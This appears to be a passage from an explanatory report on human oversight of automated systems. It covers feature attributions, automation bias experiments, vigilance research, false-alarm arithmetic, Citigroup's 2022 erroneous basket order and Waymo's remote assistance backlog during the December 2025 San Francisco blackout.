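A firm learns whether a forecast was accurate only after the event, when it may already have traded on the forecast. FMSB accepts that complexity could make it harder to detect an underperforming model, and that in a more autonomous future, opacity could slow the detection and containment of risks to the whole market.

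Defenders of output monitoring have two good replies. Independent limits cap the loss on the bad morning, even if nobody predicted it. A tester could also have run both programs on an artificial day without dealers and compared the results, with no need for an explanation. But someone has to think of that test, and an explanation showing that a model relies heavily on the time of day would strongly hint at what to try. Explanations are probably most useful here for raising suspicions that output tests can then confirm or dismiss.

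The output checks also have to be independent in practice. FirstEnergy's restart diagnostics, a kind of output monitoring, checked whether the alarm program was running but not whether it produced alarms. MISO had a separate tool for watching important groups of lines, which should have provided an independent check. But the tool's model still included the first line FirstEnergy had lost, so it did not predict the overload that the next loss would cause.

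### How to divide up a green light

A feature attribution is a common kind of explanation that divides a program's output among its inputs. Many attribution methods use the Shapley value, a way of sharing the proceeds of cooperation that comes from game theory. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) introduces it with a parliament of 100 members, in which parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2. No party can pass a law alone, but any two can, so all three have equal voting power and a Shapley value of one third each, even though C has only 2 seats.

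A player's value is the average amount that player adds on joining, taken over every possible order in which the players could join one at a time. For a machine-learning model, the players are the inputs.

A hypothetical traffic signal program has two inputs, the queue on the main road (18 cars) and the queue on the side road (2 cars). It gives the main road 44 seconds of green, and an engineer wants to know why. She first calculates how much green time the program would give the main road on average if one or both inputs were missing, using values from typical traffic in their place.

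| Inputs the program has | Green time for the main road |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20 seconds |
| Main-road queue only | 32 seconds |
| Side-road queue only | 26 seconds |
| Both | 44 seconds |

If the method considers the main-road queue first, that queue adds 12 seconds and the side-road queue then adds another 12. In the other order, the side-road queue adds 6 seconds and the main-road queue adds 18. The averages are 15 seconds for the main road and 9 for the side road. Added to the starting 20 seconds, they make exactly 44. The total always matches because the method shares the whole difference among the inputs.

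The shares depend on how the engineer fills in missing values. When the side-road queue is missing, she can draw a value from all traffic or only from times when the main road also had 18 cars waiting. Both approaches are common and can give different shares, so two competent engineers may explain the same decision differently.

The number of values to calculate also doubles with each additional input. Two inputs need four values, as in the table. *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) uses a simulated junction whose controller receives 21 inputs. An exact calculation would need about 2.1 million values for every decision, so practical tools use approximations. One of these tools, SHAP, is popular for learned signal controllers. *MARLens* (2024) combines it with decision trees trained to imitate the controller's neural networks, though the trees may not match the networks everywhere.

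### What the shares leave out

An attribution covers only what the program observes. For Ana's program, it would divide the whole green time among the vehicle counts. The shares would add up to the total, so nothing in the attribution would show that the data leave out 300 children.

It also doesn't show whether the decision was a good one. Beechey and colleagues distinguish between explaining a learned controller's behaviour, explaining the outcome and explaining a prediction of the outcome. They find that earlier Shapley-based work on such controllers often failed to separate the three clearly and did not explain outcomes at all. The 15 seconds in the example explain the program's behaviour, which was to choose a long green light, but the engineer still doesn't know whether the queue will get any shorter.

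An attribution for the present moment would also miss delayed effects. A long green light might clear the main road now but fill the short stretch before the next junction, so that nobody can move two minutes later. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), a study of industrial compressed air, recalculates each input's share at every step as pressure and demand change. This can show when a controller starts relying on a different input, but each set of shares still describes a single moment.

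Gozlan and Goldman instead predict where the program's choices could lead. Their method samples the program's choice many times in the current situation, counts how often it picks each action, and simulates the result of each one. It repeats this from every resulting situation, up to a fixed number of steps. The operator can compare the two most likely futures before deciding whether to follow the recommendation. The method needs a simulator, however, and if the simulator has no record of the closed footbridge, the children will be missing from every future it produces.

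### Do explanations help people catch errors?

An experiment can test whether people see what an opaque system is doing only if the system is sometimes wrong and the participants have to notice. Much of the research on control rooms doesn't test this. AI4REALNET, a European Union project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, has an evaluation framework with 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios, according to CORDIS, the EU's research-results service. Its human measures cover trust, usability, workload and collaboration. An open-source successor described by LF Energy will give grid operators recommendations with explanations and estimates of uncertainty. Both projects are useful groundwork, but operators' trust is a good sign only when the recommendations are reliable.

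*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct test with 11 air traffic control experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training at a French aviation school. A program proposed route changes to keep aircraft apart. It used a genetic algorithm, which searches for a good solution by repeatedly varying and selecting candidates rather than by learning from data. Every participant used two versions of the program. One showed only the proposed routes and instructions, and the other added a heatmap of the safe and dangerous routes the program had explored.

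Electrical recordings from the scalp indicated a lower mental workload with the heatmap. Participants were also slightly more willing to use that version (p = .048), though the heatmap accounted for only about 7% of the variation in their answers (η² = .072). It made almost no difference to how much they thought the tool would improve their work (η² = .003). Cartocci and colleagues measured workload and attitudes, so their results don't show whether the heatmap helped anyone reject a bad route.

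In interviews, the experts ended up preferring the plain version. They worried that the heatmap would clutter the display and hide critical information, and participants generally saw more use for it in training and planning than in live control. That fits *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025), which examined 11 goals of air traffic management and found a clear need for explanations when controllers have to document a decision, but less demand when the advice matches their own plan. The lower demand is understandable in a busy job, but a controller and a program can agree and both be wrong.

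Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) measured errors in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*. Their 57 participants had experience with AI but were not control-room staff. Each reviewed 20 alerts from a machine-learning system that detects cyberattacks on drones. The researchers chose the alerts so that the system was right on 14 and wrong on 6. One group saw only the system's verdict, another had a dashboard with feature attributions and other explanations, and a third could question a chatbot that drew on the same explanations. Participants gave an answer before and after using their interface.

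| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Switched from a wrong answer when the AI was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

The explanations raised overall accuracy by roughly one standard deviation for the dashboard and 0.8 for the chatbot. But a participant who always agreed with the system would have scored 70%. The chatbot group barely beat that, and the dashboard group did only slightly better.

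The bottom row matters most for oversight. When the system was wrong and participants had begun with the right answer, those who saw explanations usually abandoned it. The drop from 57% to 11% is about 1.2 standard deviations, a large effect. Explanations made people more likely to follow both good and bad advice, and accuracy rose because most of the advice was good. But an overseer's main job is to catch the bad advice, and people with explanations were much worse at that.

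The result comes from one small experiment on drone security, and trained operators might resist better because they know their equipment and have more to lose. Nguyen and colleagues suggest designs that force users to stop and verify the evidence. Asking people to commit to their own answer first is unlikely to be enough, because the participants in this experiment did this. A grid operator who tests the recommended switching in a separate simulation at least gets evidence that didn't come from the program that recommended it.

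## Attention, trust and the decision to intervene

Even with an accurate screen, a grid operator must be looking at it when something goes wrong, believe what she sees and decide whether to intervene. More reliable automation can make all three harder because it leaves her with less to do and fewer reasons to doubt it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic case for this view in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about industrial process plants run by conventional, rule-following computers.

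She argued that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and automate as much of the job as they can. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not automate and also has to monitor the automation. But the company installed the computer because it controls the plant better than the operator does, and the operator is now expected to check that the computer is working properly.

Bainbridge called monitoring a computer's decisions an impossible task for a human operator. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person and take more variables into account. The operator can't repeat the calculation in time, so they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the computer was given the job because human judgement was too poor, it's unclear what the operator should base that assessment on.

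Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a controller might open a valve slightly further every hour to make up for a leak, and the readings would stay normal until the valve could open no further. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to a sudden alarm, whose manual skills may have faded, has had no such preparation.

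Monitoring an automated process is very boring but carries great responsibility. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest spending on training because their operators get so little practice.

"Ironies of Automation" argues that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if these are less efficient. Most neural networks don't meet this requirement, so machine learning makes monitoring harder.

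### Half an hour at the clock

Bainbridge also argued that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Her evidence came from Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who published the first major laboratory studies of this in 1948. His participants watched a pointer move around a clock-like dial in small steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed many more double steps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

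*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on the decline in vigilance over time. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment with the kind of dial Mackworth used, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

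Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline in vigilance one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but its cause is still disputed. People may get worse at telling a signal from normal activity, become more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or briefly stop paying attention. These causes are hard to tell apart. Someone who becomes more reluctant should report fewer real signals and fewer false ones. But if she reported almost no false ones at the start, only the drop in real ones will be visible, and she will appear to have become worse at detecting signals. A reanalysis of one large study found that lapses of attention better explained an apparent loss of this kind.

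Which remedy will work depends on why operators miss faults. Breaks should help an operator whose mind wanders, but may do less for one who has learned, correctly, that faults almost never happen. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies which suggests that people start out expecting too many signals and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. If so, operators will grow more reluctant to report faults as the system becomes more reliable. Signals in some of the classic experiments came about 30 times an hour, whereas a control-room operator may wait months for a serious fault.

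### Twenty false alarms for every real one

Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring. But when faults are rare, most warnings from even a good alarm will be false. Suppose 1 in every 1,000 cases has a fault, and the alarm detects 99% of faults but also goes off in 2% of normal cases. Out of 100,000 cases, it would go off for 99 of the 100 faults and for 1,998 normal cases.

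| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 1,998 | 2,097 |
| No alarm | 1 | 97,902 | 97,903 |

Only 99 of the 2,097 alarms are real, or about 1 in 21. In general, if *p* is the proportion of cases with a fault, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the proportion of alarms that are real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Detecting more faults hardly helps, because even if the system caught every fault, only about one alarm in 21 would be real. Reducing false alarms helps far more. If the false alarm rate were 0.1% instead of 2%, about half the alarms would be real. Another option is to alert the operator only when a second alarm of the same quality also goes off. About 71% of those alerts would be real if the two alarms' errors were independent, which they are not when both alarms read the same broken sensor.

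An operator who dismissed every alarm in the table would be right about 95% of the time but would miss every fault the alarm had caught. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms are a common reason for "disuse", or relying too little on automation. Silence is very reassuring, because there is a fault in only about one in 98,000 cases where the alarm stays silent. However, that figure assumes the alarm is working, which was not the case in Ohio in 2003.

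### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Warnings can also fail when all of them are justified. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer meant to sell a $58 million basket of European shares as a hedge. The trader entered 58 million as the number of index units instead of their value, which created 349 orders worth $444 billion.

Two British regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices market conduct, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe a human error that passed through automated controls. Neither notice attributes any part of it to machine learning.

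The trader checked the order. One field on the screen normally multiplied the number of units by the index price, which was $7,684.40. But the price feed was down, so the software used −1 instead, and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the same screen showed the order's true value.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and the rest were soft. The soft warning about the basket's total value gave no figure, because the market data were missing. The trader overrode the soft warnings without scrolling through the list. A final box then showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

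| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks in the order system stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended partway through | 242 | $163 billion |
| Remained free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sales that went through | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

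The trading algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day, which helps explain why, 14 minutes later, they had reached only $1.4 billion.

Two teams could have caught the mistake. The desk that normally monitored such orders had no staff that morning because of scheduled leave, and at 08:48 it had handed over to a desk that mostly dealt with outside clients. Staff on the covering desk were answering clients' questions about the falling market and searching the newswires for a cause, and they did not escalate any of the 284 alerts about very large orders. The other team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

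The trader was the first to notice the problem, at 09:07, when a separate risk screen showed a rapidly growing short position of $800 million instead of a long position of $1.075 billion. The trader went back to the order and, after several attempts, cancelled it at 09:10:30.

Citigroup lost $48 million, and one index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling.

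Both regulators put most of the blame on the firm's controls. Its New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but its London desk had none. Such a block would have cancelled the whole order. Citigroup added one in London, set at $4 billion, 11 days after the incident. The PRA considered the failings more serious because both it and the firm's own risk and compliance staff had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls.

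The pop-up's design made careful reading unlikely. The trader would have had to go through 40 screens to view all the warnings, but could override them with one click. Most of the warnings concerned individual shares, but the trader needed to know that the whole basket was more than 7,600 times too large.

### Following bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alarm, without adequate checking. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem the machine has not flagged, as FirstEnergy's operators did during the 2003 blackout, and errors of commission, when they follow incorrect advice. Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis.

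*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a category for each one. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the product, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

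A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations offered to half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The course was evidently not enough to protect them, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

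Both experiments compared bad advice with good advice, so part of each gap may come from the absence of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, recorded participants' answers before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). Bad advice did harm, but much less than the mammogram figures alone might suggest.

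### When overriding does harm

An overseer can also do harm by trusting the system too little. Suppose the system is wrong in 2% of cases, and the overseer fixes 60% of those errors but replaces 3% of the correct outputs with wrong ones. She corrects 1.2% of all cases (60% of 2%) and introduces errors in 2.94% (3% of 98%). The error rate rises from 2% to 3.74%, even though she fixes most of the system's errors.

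In general, if *e* is the system's error rate, *r* the proportion of errors she repairs and *w* the proportion of correct outputs she wrongly overrides, oversight reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *r* > (1 − *e*) × *w*.

With these values of *r* and *w*, the overseer improves on the system only if it is wrong in more than about 4.8% of cases. If a software upgrade lowers the error rate below that level, an overseer who was useful last year can become harmful even if her own performance stays the same. At a 2% error rate, she would help only if she wrongly overrode less than about 1.2% of correct outputs.

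This calculation counts all mistakes equally, but they seldom do equal harm. If *M* is the harm from a system error that nobody fixes and *F* the harm from a needless override, oversight is worthwhile when *e* × *r* × *M* > (1 − *e*) × *w* × *F*. In the example, *M* has to be more than 2.45 times *F*. A needless change to a traffic signal might delay some drivers by 20 seconds, while a missed error might leave children stranded in the road, so oversight would easily be worthwhile. But if a needless override cuts off power to a town, the harm may strengthen the case against oversight. The calculation also assumes that the overseer is equally good at catching minor and serious errors. If she catches mostly minor ones, the average will overstate her usefulness.

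How often an overseer agrees with a system reveals little about her value. The overseer in the example would accept about 96% of outputs, and a perfect overseer would accept 98%. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The high rate could reflect automation bias or a good system. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that any test of how well people catch AI errors must also measure how often they leave correct output alone.

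*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which overriding an AI's advice hurt performance. Participants knew that the advice was 85% accurate. When the experimenter gave some of them reason to worry about how others saw them, they followed it 4.5 percentage points less often, and the answers they gave instead were right only about 25% of the time. Their performance fell by 2.7 points, to 78.2%.

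However, distrust can help. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked tables of emissions data that an AI had already filled in. Those with more negative attitudes towards AI changed more of its correct entries, but they also missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall.

### Can better conditions repair oversight?

Critics can use this evidence to argue that overseers often add little or make things worse. It fits Ben Green's scepticism about oversight policies and the review in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. As early as 1983, Bainbridge cited a study in which a computer aid worsened performance because the operator still made the decisions and checking the computer added to the workload.

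The more hopeful reading is that organisations have mostly given overseers an unworkable job and could give them a better one. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy regulator, supports parts of both views. It describes a dozen assumptions about oversight as flawed, including that operators have the authority to decide and that people and machines work better together. Its recommendations include more time for each review, training on examples of the system's failures, protection for staff who override the system, clearer interfaces and regular external audits.

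In some cases, the evidence points clearly to working conditions as a cause of poor oversight. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Poor results under those conditions are weak evidence of what a well-supported adviser could do.

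Another, more troubling case it describes is a set of experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre, in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair AI system than from an unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. More time or a clearer screen would not fix that if the employer rewards the wrong decision.

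Survey evidence suggests that experts are less prone to automation bias when the task fits their work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. All four that did not find the bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, and where studies did find it in such experts, the evidence was much weaker. Incentives may partly explain the difference, since online workers earn more by finishing quickly. But expertise does not always prevent the bias, as the radiologists' results show.

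Researchers have tested several ways to reduce automation bias. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 doctors with AI training to two groups. Both groups diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each case, based on the average of three other language models. The group with the extra information scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

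This is good evidence that a better interface can help, though the true effect could be quite small. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the case-by-case signal together, so it can't show which one helped. The signal also depends on the other models not making the same mistake as the first. Those models may detect an error that a researcher inserted more easily than one that language models tend to make.

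Other remedies have a mixed record. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, though it was not enough in the drone-security experiment. The European Data Protection Supervisor cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. In *Bias in the Loop*, however, the accuracy of the AI's entries on the first three screens did not affect how people treated the next seven. Making corrections easier looks more promising. In an experiment with 2,784 participants described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people were less likely to correct the AI's errors when doing so took extra effort.

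These tests show that better conditions can improve oversight, but not that they can make it reliable when errors are rare. Errors were common in the tests, where the AI was wrong in 12 of the 40 later mammograms and in three of the doctors' six cases. Research on vigilance suggests that people will catch a smaller share of errors when they occur in only one case in 50, or one in 1,000.

An employer could try to measure how often overseers in its own control room fix errors, but errors accumulate slowly in ordinary records. At a 2% error rate, 1,000 outputs contain about 20 errors, and an overseer who fixes 60% of errors in the long run could fix as few as 8 or as many as 16 of those by chance. Adding artificial errors to the live system would provide data faster, but Bainbridge warned that operators would then stop trusting the system. Testing staff on recorded cases or in a simulator avoids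 that problem, but people who know they are being tested expect errors and will probably catch more than they would on an ordinary shift.

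## When one person oversees many machines

An alert, well-trained overseer can still act too late. She has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and do it, and then the system has to respond. Her time budget is the time before serious harm occurs, and all five steps have to fit within it. If she is responsible for many machines, the first step can take much longer, because she may have to attend to other machines before she sees the problem.

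### Five steps in a few seconds

Noticing a problem is often the slowest step in responding to it. The Citigroup trader took about 11 minutes to notice the mistaken order but only three and a half more to cancel it, and FirstEnergy's operators took 88 minutes to realise that their alarms had stopped working.

Overseers respond much faster when they get a prompt warning. The times below are invented but plausible for a trader who sees an alert about a runaway algorithm and for a remote worker who answers a query from a robotaxi at a junction.

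| Step | Stopping the algorithm | Answering the robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 2 seconds | 1 second, if someone is free |
| Understand | 5 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Decide | 3 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Act | 1 second | 5 seconds |
| Take effect | Almost instant | Under 1 second |
| Total | About 11 seconds | About 31 seconds |

If a trader takes 11 seconds to stop an algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, the algorithm will have sent 11,000 orders by then. Even if the trader took only one second, it would have sent 1,000.

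Traffic is slower, but still too fast for a remote worker to choose a gap. An oncoming car 70 metres away at 50 km/h will arrive in about five seconds. The robotaxi's own software has to judge that gap, and a remote worker can help only with decisions that can wait. A car stopped at a junction where the traffic lights have failed can wait 31 seconds without endangering its passengers, but that delay may endanger a patient in an ambulance stuck behind it.

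### How remote assistance works

Much of the public information about remote assistance comes from letters that seven companies wrote to US Senator Edward Markey in 2026. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told him that if nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck must still remain safe, for example by pulling off the freeway.

When Waymo's software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to an available agent certified for that kind of question. Waymo's letter gives examples ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The agent usually answers within seconds, then returns to a shared pool to wait for a request from another vehicle. The software can reject the advice. Agents do not continuously watch a particular car or group of cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

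The company told Markey that its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies, so in those cases the agent has no effect on the decision. A Waymo car would normally treat a failed traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but at least until the end of 2025 it sometimes asked an agent to confirm that it could go. It waited for the answer, so the agent was in the loop for that decision.

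Waymo introduced these confirmations early in its deployment as an extra precaution. They had worked well enough in smaller power cuts, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's first account of what happened in a large one.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Most of the evidence about what robotaxis did during the outage comes from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers. In the first, Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions. The second, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also represents the views of the city's police, fire and emergency management departments.

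| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Some traffic signals have already failed |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to their depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual volume |
| 5:28 pm | City staff call Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance |
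| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call about a car blocking fire crews on Grant Avenue |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of robotaxi problems than at any other time that day |

Waymo says the surge in requests slowed its agents' responses, so some cars stood still at dark junctions and added to the congestion. The cars also crossed many junctions successfully, and Waymo counted more than 7,000 crossings of dark signals that day.

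The surge can't explain the car outside the substation, which was in the firefighters' way more than two and a half hours before the requests began to pile up. Waymo said in its filing that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. That may be true, since a car can block a fire engine for other reasons.

The ambulance set out at 5:14 pm for an address near Natoma and 7th Streets and came upon a stopped Waymo car on the way. At 5:55 pm, 27 minutes after the first call, staff called again to ask when a recovery team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. SFMTA does not report what happened to the patient.

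Waymo has a hotline for emergency services. Between about 3 and 8 pm, the city's dispatchers called it 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. These dispatchers also handle the city's emergency calls, and they received 3,978 that day, compared with an average of 2,785. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The problem therefore delayed calls about it from the people who could have told Waymo which cars mattered most.

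The hotline had also failed before. On 8 June 2025, during an earlier activation of the city's emergency centre, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. The blackout was unusually large, but Waymo already had evidence that the hotline could fail when the city needed it.

The time budget also applies to Waymo as a whole. Signals had been failing for five hours when requests surged, and the company took nearly another hour to suspend the service. The suspension stopped new rides, but cars stayed on the streets until Waymo could park them or bring them back.

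### What 1,593 stops can show

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the area without power. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the CPUC defines as stops of at least 120 seconds in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. The CPUC did not require companies to report such stops in detail until a 2024 decision changed the rules.

SFCTA mistakes stops for vehicles when it says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled that night. There were about 1.9 stops per vehicle, and some cars may have had many while others had none.

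Waymo also cautions that dark signals did not cause all the stops. Some cars may have been waiting to merge in heavy traffic or stuck behind a stopped vehicle. The company says it can't be certain that a car needed the help it received unless an expert reviews the stop. The caution is reasonable, since the power cut would have slowed traffic even without robotaxis. It also means that nobody outside the company can tell how many stops the backlog caused.

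Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo staff or others had to retrieve the rest by hand, at least 63 according to SFCTA. The 96% would include any car that eventually drove on, whether it had stood for three minutes or 40. The CPUC had asked how long the stoppages lasted before Waymo took corrective action, but the company's reply gives the time of the suspension and not the length of the stops.

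The city's own records describe specific incidents but miss many others, because staff were busy with the emergency. SFMTA found 42 separate reports between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved robotaxis blocking public transport, and one bus or tram was 41 minutes late. About a quarter mentioned more than one robotaxi, and stopped cars can block one another. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city had documented at least four.

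### How a ten-minute surge builds a queue

Waymo has not published how many requests its agents received that evening, so this example uses invented rates to show how quickly such a system can fall behind.

Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds to handle a request. Together they can clear 140 a minute. If 200 a minute arrive, the backlog grows by 60 a minute, and after ten minutes 600 requests are waiting. A new request then waits 600 ÷ 140 minutes, or about 4 minutes and 17 seconds, before an agent opens it.

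| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 5 | 300 | 2 min 9 s |
| 10 | 600 | 4 min 17 s |
| 20 | 1,200 | 8 min 34 s |

More generally, if *a* requests arrive each minute and the agents can clear *c*, the backlog after *t* minutes is (*a* − *c*) × *t*, and a new request waits (*a* − *c*) × *t* / *c* minutes. Less than five minutes into the surge, new requests would wait more than two minutes, which is long enough to count as a stoppage event if the car can't proceed without an answer.

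The delay continues after the surge ends. If requests fall to 80 a minute after ten minutes, the agents can reduce the backlog by 60 a minute, so they need another ten minutes to catch up.

Small increases in the time each request takes also lengthen the wait a great deal. If confusion on the streets raises that time from 30 seconds to 45, the same agents can clear only about 93 requests a minute, and the wait after ten minutes is more than 11 minutes.

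The example assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate, as they might if more and more signals were failing. With a fixed number of cars, the backlog would eventually level off, because a waiting car doesn't send new requests. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once in every five minutes of driving. They start by sending 200 requests a minute, but the agents can answer only 140, which is how many 700 moving cars would send. The queue therefore settles at about 300 stopped cars. An engineer who looked only at the number of waiting requests would see a stable system, even though 30% of the fleet was blocking the road.

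### Why the average number of requests is a poor guide

A daily average can hide long waits, so a company could look at its records and conclude that 70 agents were plenty. Suppose requests arrive at 60 a minute all day, except for ten minutes when they arrive at 200. The daily average is about 61 a minute, or 44% of what the agents can handle, but a car that asked for help at the worst moment would wait more than four minutes.

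Sharing agents among many cars works well when the cars run into trouble independently. A badly parked lorry in Phoenix has no effect on a car in Los Angeles, so busy moments in one place tend to be offset by quiet ones elsewhere. If independent requests averaged 100 a minute, the total would exceed 140 in only about one minute in 16,000, a risk a manager could reasonably accept.

During a blackout, cars' requests for help are no longer independent. Hundreds of cars running the same software meet the same unusual condition at the same time and send the same question. A team of human agents large enough to handle scattered problems may be far too small for a shared one, and years of normal records would not show the shortfall. If cities share a pool of agents, a surge in San Francisco could also delay answers to cars elsewhere.

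Human drivers faced the same dark signals that evening, but each could use their own judgement without waiting for a remote agent to become free. They also caused plenty of congestion, but their mistakes and hesitations did not all depend on one group of remote staff.

Waymo reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. That would be a very large benefit, and the San Francisco filings don't contradict the figure. But crashes per mile don't measure how a fleet behaves when hundreds of cars need help at once.

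### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

As of 17 February 2026, eight weeks after the blackout, Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The number of agents working on the night of the blackout may have been different. The ratio is only a rough guide to workload, because not every car is on the road at once and not every agent is certified to answer every question. About half of the agents were in the Philippines and half in the United States, where the whole specialist team for collisions and emergency services was based.

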